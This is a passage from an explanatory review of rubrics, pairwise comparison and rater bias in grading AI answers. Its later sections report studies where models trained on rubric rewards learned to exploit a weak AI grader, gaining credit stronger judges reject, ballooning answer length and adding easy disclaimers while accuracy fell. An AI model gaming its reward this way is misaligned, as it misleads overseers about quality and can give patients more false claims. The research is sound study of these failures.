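With the rubric, all four average scores fell, and the correct essay lost more than the polished one. Among education students, the polished essay's lead grew from 6.8 points to 9.5. Among business students, the correct essay's 5.3-point lead almost disappeared. The two comparisons combined show that the rubric lowered the correct essay's score by about 3.5 points more than the polished essay's, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 6 calculated from the reported test statistics. The rubric therefore failed a small validity test, since the researchers had designed the essays so that the correct one deserved the higher grade.

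The scores for the separate criteria suggest why:

| Criterion | Maximum | Polished essay | Correct essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and clarity | 25 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Understanding and synthesis of argument | 25 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Goals and implications of globalisation | 25 | 18.2 | 16.1 |
| Support and citation of sources | 15 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Writing mechanics | 10 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Total | 100 | 68.2 | 58.8 |

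The polished essay led by 9.4 points, but only 2.5 of those came from the criterion for mechanics. Deleting that criterion would still have left it 6.9 points ahead. Its good prose apparently raised its scores for understanding and for answering the question. The raters also gave it 8.7 points out of 15 for support and citations, although it cited nothing. The correct essay, which did cite sources, received only 0.6 points more. Some raters may have credited "support" in a looser sense, since the question didn't ask for citations, but that would hardly explain why citing sources earned so little.

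The total gap of 9.4 is less reliable than the comparison within each group. The criterion scores for the polished essay come from 287 ratings, although the two groups that graded it had only 156 members, and the extra ratings must have been higher on average. A few citation scores are also above the maximum of 15, so there were errors in the data.

Psychologists call this pattern the halo effect, after a 1920 paper by Edward Thorndike. A rater's general impression of a person or a piece of work influences her scores for separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers showed the same effect when they marked irrelevant answers down for factual errors. When a rubric has separate criteria, the general impression can affect more of the scores, and adding them together counts it several times.

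The halo effect may not be the only cause. Rezaei and Lovorn asked raters to justify their grades, and several replied that a student who hadn't bothered to check the spelling deserved a poor grade. Those raters may have understood the correct essay and still decided to punish carelessness. Training them to notice content would not help much if they disagree with the rubric about what an essay is for. A developer can find such raters by asking for reasons, and can then explain why mechanics carry so little weight or assign the work to someone else.

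The experiment was a harsh test. Almost none of the raters had specific training in using this rubric, and some thought it too broad. The researchers also gave the worse answer good prose and the better answer bad prose, whereas in most classrooms good writers tend to know more too. But the mismatch that the researchers had to construct often occurs in answers from AI models, because a model can write a false claim as fluently as a true one.

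Quinn's teachers did better because they had a simpler task. They answered one question about one short piece of writing, and they could ignore the name without having to judge anything else. Rezaei and Lovorn's raters had to look past polished prose and decide how well an essay on globalisation showed "understanding", a vague criterion that left plenty of room for a general impression to influence the score.

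### Changing the rating scale

For about a century, employers have been trying to improve the scales managers use to rate their staff. They have varied the number of points, the labels, and whether each point has a description of typical behaviour. In 1980, the psychologists Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed the research on rating formats and concluded that changing the format had achieved very little. They called for a moratorium on such studies.

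Their advice was influential. Landy recalled some thirty years later that they had considered hundreds of articles and urged researchers to pay more attention to how raters think. The National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991) credits them with first articulating a wider shift away from the statistical properties of scales.

Later critics objected that most of the earlier studies had judged success by counting "rating errors", such as giving everyone high marks, giving everyone middling marks, or giving the same person similar marks on every quality. But an employee who is careful, punctual and good with customers should get high marks for all three. A manager who rates her accurately will seem to show the halo effect, and a new form that made him spread out his marks would reduce the "error" while making the ratings less accurate. Landy himself lifted the moratorium in 2009.

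The disappointing results are therefore weaker evidence against rubrics than they first appear, because a format's effect on rating errors doesn't show whether it would pass the reliance test or the validity test. The results do give a developer reason to doubt any claim that a rubric has eliminated the halo effect because scores on different criteria are now less alike.

A revision can also target the rubric's score levels. In *Building a Better Rubric* (2015), Janssen, Meier and Trace analysed how a well-known rubric for essays by learners of English had worked for 524 examinees. They used a Rasch model, which places examinees and score levels on a common scale and so reveals levels that raters don't really distinguish. The levels weren't distinct enough, so the researchers redesigned them, had two people from outside the programme try the new version on a sample of 80, and repeated the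 analysis. They still saw room for further adjustment.

That revision aimed to separate the levels more clearly, which is worth doing. If a rubric offers 25 points for organisation and nobody can tell an essay that deserves 17 from one that deserves 18, the extra points only add noise. But a Rasch analysis is based on the raters' own scores, so if all the raters overvalue polish, the levels can be clearly distinct and still separate polished essays from unpolished ones. A revision of this kind can make scores more consistent without passing the reliance test or the validity test.

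### Training people to use a standard

A clearer scale may achieve little if each rater has a different idea of what good work looks like. Frame-of-reference training is meant to give them a shared one. The trainer explains what each quality covers and what counts as good, average and poor performance. Raters then typically practise on examples, and the trainer tells them how their scores compare with experts' scores. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley proposed this method in 1981 because training people to avoid rating errors had produced inconsistent results.

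Frame-of-reference training has much better support than changes of format do. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined more than four times as many studies as a 1994 meta-analysis and concluded that the training makes ratings more accurate. One of the largest improvements was in differential accuracy, which measures how well a rater's scores on each quality distinguish better performers from worse ones.

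That is the kind of accuracy a developer needs for comparing answers. A rater who scores every answer ten points too high will still choose the better one, but a rater can get the average score exactly right and still rank the answers in the wrong order. These studies come closer to passing the validity test than most research on rubrics because they compare ratings with a separate standard, though that standard is usually expert ratings. If the experts are also impressed by confident delivery, the training will teach raters to make the same mistake.

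It's also unclear how much explaining the standards to raters helps. In an experiment with a stricter control group than usual, repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback strengthened the effect. The content of the training brought raters into closer agreement but didn't seem to make them more accurate. If the training budget is small, it's probably better to spend less of it on lectures about the rubric and more on practice with answers whose correct scores are known.

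Short training sessions for crowdworkers have produced smaller gains. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether passages came from a human or from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes, mostly a little over 100 words long. Without training, 390 evaluators were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. When they explained their answers, they mentioned form, such as grammar and style, almost twice as often as content.

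The researchers then tried three kinds of training, each with 390 new evaluators. One group received instructions that named repetition and factual errors as useful clues, and grammar, spelling and style as misleading ones. Another practised on three passages and saw the right answer with an explanation each time. The last group compared three pairs of passages, each with one written by a human and one by a machine, and got the same kind of feedback.

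| Training | Correct judgements | Pay per evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $1.25 |
| Instructions | 52% | $1.25 |
| Worked examples | 55% | $1.75 |
| Paired comparisons | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the improvement from worked examples was statistically significant overall, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes individually. The instructions most resemble a typical rubric revision, a written direction to look at the facts and not the style. They cost nothing extra, but Clark and colleagues note that they were the easiest training to ignore.

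The examples changed what evaluators looked at far more than how often they were right. In a sample of comments from evaluators who had seen the examples, the share about form fell from 47% to 33%, and the share about content doubled to 50%. A developer who read only those comments might overestimate how much the examples had helped. Evaluators also became more confident, choosing "definitely" for about 65% of passages instead of 50%, a larger increase than the five-point gain in accuracy justifies. They still agreed very little with one another, and the groups that agreed more were not more accurate.

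In the lens model's terms, the training seems to have led the evaluators to give more weight to better cues, but those cues may not have contained enough information. A short story about a pirate has few facts to check. A news article has more, but the evaluators would have needed outside sources to check them.

Current models write much better than GPT-3 did, so these figures are out of date for AI text. The experiment is still very useful as evidence about training because the researchers knew who had written each passage and could check the raters' answers without relying on anyone's opinion. But deciding who wrote something is a different task from deciding how good it is, and three practice passages are very little training. The result is a reason to expect little from a revised instruction sheet, but it doesn't justify giving up on proper training.

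### Which edits to try first

Defining the rubric's levels is an easy first step. Quinn's results give it some support, and Rezaei and Lovorn cite research in which more detailed descriptions made raters substantially more consistent. Each level should be described by what the rater would find in the answer or in a source, because a description like "shows excellent understanding" leaves her to fall back on her impression. For the ibuprofen question, the lowest level for accuracy might be "at least one claim about the drug contradicts the reference sheet". If the rater has the sheet in front of her, that wording gives her a reason to look up the sentence about meals.

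There is better evidence for worked examples than for instructions. The set should include a polished answer that contains a false sentence, a long answer that deserves its high grade, and a short answer that leaves out something important. If every long example is bad, raters may just learn to mark down long answers.

Scoring one criterion at a time may work less well than its popularity suggests. Rezaei and Lovorn's raters gave five separate scores after reading the essay and grading it as a whole, and good prose seems to have influenced most of those scores. A developer could have raters score accuracy for every answer in a batch before scoring any other criterion, or give each criterion to a different person. This would keep one score from directly influencing the next. However, a person who scores only accuracy can still find a confident answer more accurate, so these changes may reduce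 the halo effect without eliminating it.

For criteria about whether something is present, a rubric can require raters to copy out the passage that earns the credit. Nobody in these experiments tried this, but it would have made it harder to award 8.7 points for citations that weren't there. Copying works less well for accuracy, since raters can't copy out the absence of a false claim. They could instead list the claims they checked and where they checked them, which takes longer but shows which claims they skipped.

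An edited-pair test can show whether a halo effect remains after a rubric is revised. The developer makes a polished and a clumsy version of an answer that cites no sources. Both should get no credit for citations. If raters give the polished one more credit, the new wording hasn't stopped them from grading their overall impression, and another rewording probably won't either.

All these experiments used writing that was already finished, so none of them tested how well the new rubric works when writers optimise for it. A student who learns that the citation box must be filled will put something in it, and the rater will then have to check whether the source exists.

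## Itemised rubrics or side-by-side comparison

If raters score five criteria from one overall impression, a developer might consider dropping the criteria and asking raters which of two answers is better. This would take raters less time, and they might notice differences that the rubric omits. But they would also be freer to choose an answer that merely looks thorough.

### How comparative judgement works

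Education researchers call this method comparative judgement. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put a value on one thing alone. *Comparative judgement in education research* describes the usual procedure. Several assessors each make many choices, for example between two pieces of pupils' writing, and a statistical model by Bradley and Terry turns the choices into a score for each piece. The model gives piece $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

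$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

A piece that leads another by 0.7 in strength wins about two thirds of their comparisons. Many reward models learn from raters' choices using the same formula, which converts a difference in strength into a probability of winning.

Some supporters of comparative judgement call it intrinsically valid because experts make the choices. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* disputes this claim. In a reply on a Loughborough University blog, researchers who use the method largely agree that the claim would be a weak basis for major educational reforms. Experts can respond to visible features too, as the padded NeurIPS reviews showed. According to *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements*, judges in pilot exercises mostly worked question by question, relied on the mark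 scheme and seldom mentioned superficial features. That is mildly reassuring, but people often fail to mention features that influence them.

### Thirty legal tasks graded both ways

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats directly in *JudgmentBench*. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience and chose 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause. Harvey, a legal AI company, supplied the tasks, each with a rubric written by legal experts.

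The researchers needed outputs whose quality was known without using either format, so they had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write each piece of work at three levels. The prompt asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. For each task, a lawyer received one output at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared every pair, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated formats from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

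| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the output meant to be better | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median minutes per judgement | 1.92 | 4.73 |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which a lawyer preferred the output meant to be better, or gave it a higher score. A tied rubric score counts as half a win. Comparison also had the higher win rate for all eight AI graders tested.

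The intended order reflects what the model was prompted to produce, which may differ from what it produced. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found this kind of variation realistic. However, the seven lawyers with 20 or more years' experience matched the intended order in only 56% of their comparisons, compared with 75% for the three lawyers with three years or less. With so few lawyers, the difference may be due to chance, or senior lawyers may have a different idea of excellent work.

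### Why the two measures differ so much

Side-by-side comparison leads itemised rubrics by 0.758 on rank correlation but by only 0.127 on win rate. The win rate counts each judgement separately, while the rank correlation pools all the lawyers' judgements on a task and measures whether the pooled ranking puts the three levels in the right order.

Pooling comparisons gives a much more reliable ranking than a single comparison does. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If 17 independent lawyers each have a 67% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons ranked good above intermediate in 93% of tasks, excellent above intermediate in 97%, and excellent above good in 83%. Two lawyers judging the same pair of levels agreed only 55% of the time, so a pooled ranking can be accurate even when individual lawyers often disagree.

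The correlation's coarse scale also exaggerates the gap. With three levels and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect ordering lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

Pooling scores helped the rubric much less, and it ordered each pair of levels correctly in only 53% to 60% of tasks. Averaging more scores removes random error, but the average still reflects what the criteria reward, so adding raters won't recover a difference between levels that the criteria miss.

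The pooled result is therefore the relevant one for a developer who can afford 17 judgements per pair, while a single judgement can be expected to be right about two thirds of the time. But pooling also strengthens any bias the raters share. In this experiment, the output meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so lawyers who slightly preferred longer outputs and ignored quality could have produced the same excellent ranking.

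### Reversing which output is longer

To investigate this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for another 300 comparisons. They took pairs the lawyer had already judged, kept the excellent output, and regenerated the intermediate one to exceed the excellent one's length by about as much as it had previously fallen short. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate output would have about 3,000.

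Before the change, the lawyers had preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs. Afterwards they preferred it in 43.7%. To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers used a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $L$ is the excellent output's advantage from being longer, and $Q$ is its advantage from everything else. $L$ is half the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points. The original advantage above chance was 20.3 points, so $Q$ is 7.0 points and length accounts for about 66% of the advantage. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

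The model assumes that being longer helped the excellent output as much as being shorter hurt it, and that nothing else changed. Both assumptions could be wrong. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 words may impress a lawyer more than going from 2,000 to 3,000. In that case, being shorter hurt the excellent output less than being longer had helped it, and length accounted for more than 66% of the original advantage. But an AI model told to write 3,000 words may find more useful things to say. If better content in the new outputs caused 10 points of the drop, $L$ would be about 8.3 points, and length's share of the original advantage would be about 41%.

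Even a correct estimate of $L$ would not measure bias alone. The prompt for excellent work asked for depth and completeness, which usually take more words, so a lawyer who preferred the longer output may have been rewarding its content. But then a larger difference in length should probably have mattered more than it did. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the output meant to be better 64% of the time when the difference was smallest and 66% when it was largest. Padding the outputs without adding content would be a better test.

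The lawyers may not have read all the extra text. In half the original pairs, one output was longer by about 600 words or more. Most people would need over two minutes to read that much, but the median comparison took less than two minutes. Some lawyers had already seen the outputs in an earlier comparison, but many probably skimmed. Yang and colleagues accept that the time saved may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer output.

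Switching to comparison therefore doesn't reliably stop raters from rewarding length. The experiment doesn't show that rubrics are better, though, because the researchers reversed the lengths only for comparisons. Their model implies a win rate of 57.0% for outputs of equal length, close to the rubric's 54.2%, but the rubric figure still includes any credit the longer outputs got for length.

### Criteria that miss the difference

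Another likely cause of the rubric's weak result is that its criteria usually gave better and worse outputs the same score. Yang and colleagues compared outputs at different levels on each criterion that awards points, and about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between excellent and intermediate outputs, the better one received more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. The rubrics averaged 13 criteria, so the better output led by roughly half a criterion, which random scoring errors can easily hide.

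The result is probably due to criteria that covered the wrong things. In five of the rubrics, 67 of 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, and most of those matched completeness. If a criterion gives credit for mentioning a notice period, for example, two memos could both earn it even though only one explains what happens if the client misses the deadline. Total scores varied widely, so the outputs weren't all getting full marks. Penalties don't explain the result either, because removing them hardly changed the human rankings.

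The ibuprofen rubric has the same weakness, since no criterion covers the false sentence about meals. Before using a rubric, a developer can have specialists choose some pairs of answers that clearly differ in quality, then check which criteria distinguish the better answer from the worse one. If none do, the specialists should explain why the better answer is better, and the developer can turn that into a criterion. Criteria that produce ties may still be worth keeping. For example, every current answer may advise seeing a doctor, but a later version of the system might not.

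The penalties had a larger effect when GPT-5.4, an AI model, graded the outputs. From intermediate to excellent outputs, the average points awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but the average deduction grew from 1.9 to 3.0. A longer output contains more claims that could be wrong. If those deductions were correct, the rubric penalised real faults, and the outputs may have been wrongly labelled excellent.

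### Comparison makes every difference count for more

Tests of AI graders suggest why comparison can do well in one experiment and badly in another. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the answer a grader had liked less and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The grader then changed its preference about 35% of the time when comparing the answers, but only 9% of the time when scoring them separately. In another test, where both answers followed every instruction, graders gave equal scores at least 85% of the time when scoring separately, but declared a tie at most 7% of the time when comparing.

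Scoring responses separately may reduce distraction partly because it is less sensitive to differences of any kind. *PersEvalBench* (2026) used pairs in which one response made a known error in how it used personal information about the user. When AI graders scored the responses separately, they gave tied scores to 35.9% of the pairs and ranked only 63.0% correctly. When they compared the responses side by side, they ranked 89.0% correctly.

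Side-by-side comparison seems to make graders more sensitive to all differences, relevant or not. Sensitivity to length improved the results in *JudgmentBench*, where length was correlated with intended quality, but sensitivity to style made results worse when Tripathi and colleagues deliberately separated style from quality. Training can also separate such features from quality.

Some of the resulting errors are easy to reduce. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that presentation order biased AI graders by 1.23 times the median difference the comparison was meant to detect, so graders should see each pair in both orders. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that AI graders picked winners even when the scores they gave each answer separately did not differ significantly, and often reversed their choice when asked again. Developers should therefore repeat close comparisons or allow ties.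 None of these steps helps if a grader consistently prefers the longer answer.

### Instructions that reward formatting

Raters who compare answers usually have written instructions, which can reward a visible feature as directly as a rubric criterion can. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for a dataset that Nvidia uses to train reward models. Three to five people judged most pairs. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, then said which answer was better and by how much.

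The guidelines list four priorities in order: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Under correctness, raters should search the internet when unsure, prefer an answer that challenges a false premise, and prefer expressed uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. These rules protect well against rewarding a merely confident tone. But when the user hasn't asked for a particular format, raters should prefer the better-formatted answer. Clarity includes a penalty for unnecessary length, but raters should prefer the shorter answer only if the two tie on everything else.

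One of the worked examples compares two correct answers about photosynthesis. According to the sample explanation, the longer one, which includes lists, is slightly better because of its style, formatting and additional facts.

A rater who followed these guidelines for the ibuprofen answers would correctly choose the short one if she looked up the claim about meals, because correctness would decide the comparison. If she skimmed and missed the error, the answers would seem equally correct, and formatting would favour the long one.

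A developer who finds that ratings favour headings should read the instructions before blaming the raters. Wang and colleagues' raters seldom mentioned style in their explanations, and the researchers take this as a sign that the guidance kept the raters focused on substance. This is weak evidence, as the PRISM explanations showed.

Nvidia's revised guidelines, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), no longer treat formatting as a separate priority and count it only as part of clarity. Length should normally have no direct effect, although raters should still slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers. It is hard to tell from the two datasets whether the revision reduced the credit raters gave for formatting, because the questions, answering models and raters also changed.

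### Choosing and combining the formats

Side-by-side comparison works well when a developer wants to rank a fixed set of outputs and raters can recognise quality more easily than they can define it. It doesn't establish whether the winner is good enough to use, and a choice alone doesn't record the rater's reason. Itemised rubrics work well for requirements that can be stated in advance, particularly those that raters might not check without a prompt. They also let a developer see where an answer lost marks.

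Using both formats can preserve information that either alone would lose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness scores first and the comparisons second. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, this model scored 93.7, compared with 93.0 for a model trained on scores alone and 92.7 for one trained on comparisons alone. The gain is small, and Nvidia's later paper criticises the benchmark for artefacts that could bias its results.

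For the ibuprofen question, the rubric could come first and cover only what a hurried reader would miss. One person would check each answer's claims against a reference sheet and remove any answer in which they found a dangerous error, however polished it was. Other raters would then compare the remaining answers for usefulness and clarity. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest using rubrics to inform comparisons, without adding up the scores, but they leave this to future work. The checking still takes time, and the raters may still overvalue length among accurate answers.

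Disagreements between the formats are useful too. If an answer wins the comparison but loses on the rubric, a pharmacist can look for the reason. The raters may have liked its headings and missed an error, or noticed a real strength that no criterion covers. In the second case, the developer can add a criterion for it. Turning every preference into a criterion without this check would write the raters' biases into the rubric.

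## What training does to a fixed rubric

The teachers and lawyers graded finished work, but a system in training keeps changing in response to its scores, so it can learn to produce whatever a fixed rubric or its grader rewards by mistake.

### From a checklist to a reward

In the formula from Gunjal and colleagues, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. Mahmoud and colleagues use a version that also allows negative weights:

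$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

As before, each criterion has a weight, $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the AI grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and an answer that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight. Dividing by the total points available keeps every score between 0 and 1, so questions with long rubrics don't count for more than questions with short ones.

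Here are the points for the two ibuprofen answers under a rubric with four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lists warning signs | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Makes a false statement about the drug | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Score | 2.2 in all | 1.9 / 2.2 = 0.86 | 2.0 / 2.2 = 0.91 |

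The long answer scores higher even though this grader catches its false sentence about meals, because the rubric gives more points for a list of warning signs than for avoiding a false statement.

Training then compares answers to the same question. Suppose the system writes 16 answers, 12 like the short one and 4 like the long one, for an average score of 0.875. GRPO, the training method in all the experiments below, makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. In its original form, it also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group. With only two kinds of answer, the long ones would then get the same push whether they beat the average by 0.045 or by 0.45.

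### What rubric rewards achieved at first

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For comparison, they trained the same model with a method in which each answer was rated once, from 1 to 10, without a rubric. The best rubric method scored higher than this comparison, by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

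The best method, which beat the weighted average, gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, leaving the grader to weigh the criteria. It had a smaller lead over a method that gave the grader a reference answer for comparison but no rubric.

GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers in both training and testing, so a system that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have kept that advantage on the test. The multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem, and the gain there was much smaller. The experiment is good evidence that a rubric improves on an unguided rating, but it doesn't show how much of the HealthBench gain would remain with a different grader.

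### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues studied this by training a closely related model with two graders. The weak grader, again GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of three stronger judge models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with that majority on 92% in both subjects but cost much more to run. The three judges took no part in training.

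Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the grader credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous check, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three judges say the answer doesn't meet it. The sums cover all the criteria for 300 test questions. If an ibuprofen answer newly gets credit for blood pressure (0.7) and warning signs (0.3), but the judges find no statement about blood pressure in it, the rate for that answer is 0.7. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a similar quantity, but it uses a single stronger judge and doesn't limit the quantity to new credit.

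| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate could have risen even if the system wasn't getting better at exploiting the grader, because a steady amount of mistaken credit makes up a growing share of new credit once real improvements stop. But other measures also stalled or fell. With the weak grader, the medical training score kept rising almost to the end, while the judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving. On HealthBench, graded by a different AI model, the system trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The system trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Training with the weak grader therefore helped at first, and stopping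 earlier would have preserved more of the benefit.

Each combination of subject and grader had only one training run, so some of the contrast could be due to chance. Mahmoud and colleagues did repeat the medical run with the weak grader on two larger models, one twice the size and the other four to five times. In both models, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a larger model did not reduce exploitation.

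The judges also make mistakes. On a separate set of answers that human experts had marked criterion by criterion, the judges scored between 79 and 81 on an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training grader scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The judges were therefore about as accurate as the strong grader they were checking, and when they rejected 15–21% of its new credit, they may sometimes have been wrong. The much higher rejection rates for the weak grader are harder to explain by judge error.

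Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit that all the judges rejected, and used AI models to sort them into the three kinds of error from the ibuprofen example. Partly met criteria accounted for 36%, unstated claims or reasons for 35%, and loose matches of topic for 29%. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, so a developer who upgrades the grader should expect fewer errors of the same kinds.

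All three kinds probably favour answers that touch on many topics, since each topic gives a lenient grader something to match. That would fit the growth in length. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long in training with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one.

The researchers also tried putting the rubric in the model's instructions. Even before training, the judges then gave the model 0.75 in medicine, about twice the best score it reached when trained with the weak grader and not shown the rubric. The model could already write most of what the criteria covered and mainly needed to be told what they were.

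Mahmoud and colleagues used this to build a warning sign that takes little compute. They had the model write answers with the rubric visible, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap narrowed as the judges' scores rose, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of their peak. With the weak grader, the training score gave no comparable signal to stop. But the gap method treats answers written to the rubric as the ideal, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

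### When the rubric itself favours worse answers

To look for such omissions, the researchers compared the medical system trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 500 questions. The same three judges compared the answers with and without each question's rubric. They preferred the trained system on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

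The judges working without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues call rubric-free still had criteria. Their instructions named the first five qualities in the table and told them to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice and leads to the right verdict on the two ibuprofen answers. But it favours the untrained model's shorter answers, so the 78.4% depends partly on how the researchers defined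 quality. Judges with more neutral instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often.

The trained system's answers contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims of every kind. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As training raised the number of presence criteria an answer met, the number of claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.44), and so did the number of incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.01). If one claim in five is wrong, going from 5 claims to 15 raises the average number of errors from one to three. Some readers would accept that in exchange for the extra information, but a patient who acts on one of the errors could be worse off.

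Using a stronger grader prevented much of the decline in overall quality. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. The remaining decline can't all be attributed to the rubric, because the strong grader still gave some credit that the judges rejected.

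The decline was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the trained system lost 0.24 points overall. A likely reason is that answers to these questions grew less, to 1.7 times their original length. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, but those can't explain the smaller drop in these ratings, because the system didn't train on them and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them.

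### Why faults are harder to list than contents

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics gave too much weight to presence criteria. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) gives a practical way to distinguish presence criteria from absence criteria by their wording alone. "Correctly states that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" is a presence criterion despite the word "correctly", because it requires one particular fact. "Contains no errors" is an absence criterion.

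In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, are among the easiest things to add to any medical answer, and they rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

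The faults had little effect on the score. Multiplied by their weights, the changes on presence criteria added about 13.4 percentage points, and those on absence criteria took away about 0.2. Even if the trained system had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

This imbalance is easy to create. A pharmacist can list what a good ibuprofen answer contains in a few minutes, especially with a model answer to work from, but could never list every false claim an answer might make. An answer might say ibuprofen is harmless with a meal, at night, at half the dose, or for people whose blood pressure is under control. The pharmacist would have to guess which of these claims the system will produce, including after training has changed it.

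A general item such as "makes no false statement about the drug" covers them all but is harder to grade. The grader can credit a presence criterion after finding one passage, but has to check every claim in the answer to credit the general item, which takes more work for longer answers.

Penalties don't always help, because some punish omissions. Gunjal and colleagues publish a sample rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient. Its only penalty is for failing to mention the risks of correcting the problem too quickly, which encourages the system to add content, just as a presence criterion would.

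Gunjal and colleagues also tried removing all the penalty items from their rubrics, and the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without them. They suggest that the AI-written penalties were too vague or irrelevant to matter, because writing good ones requires anticipating how the model will fail. The test also may not have captured the full benefit of penalties, since HealthBench gives 76% of its own weight to presence criteria, by Mahmoud and colleagues' count.

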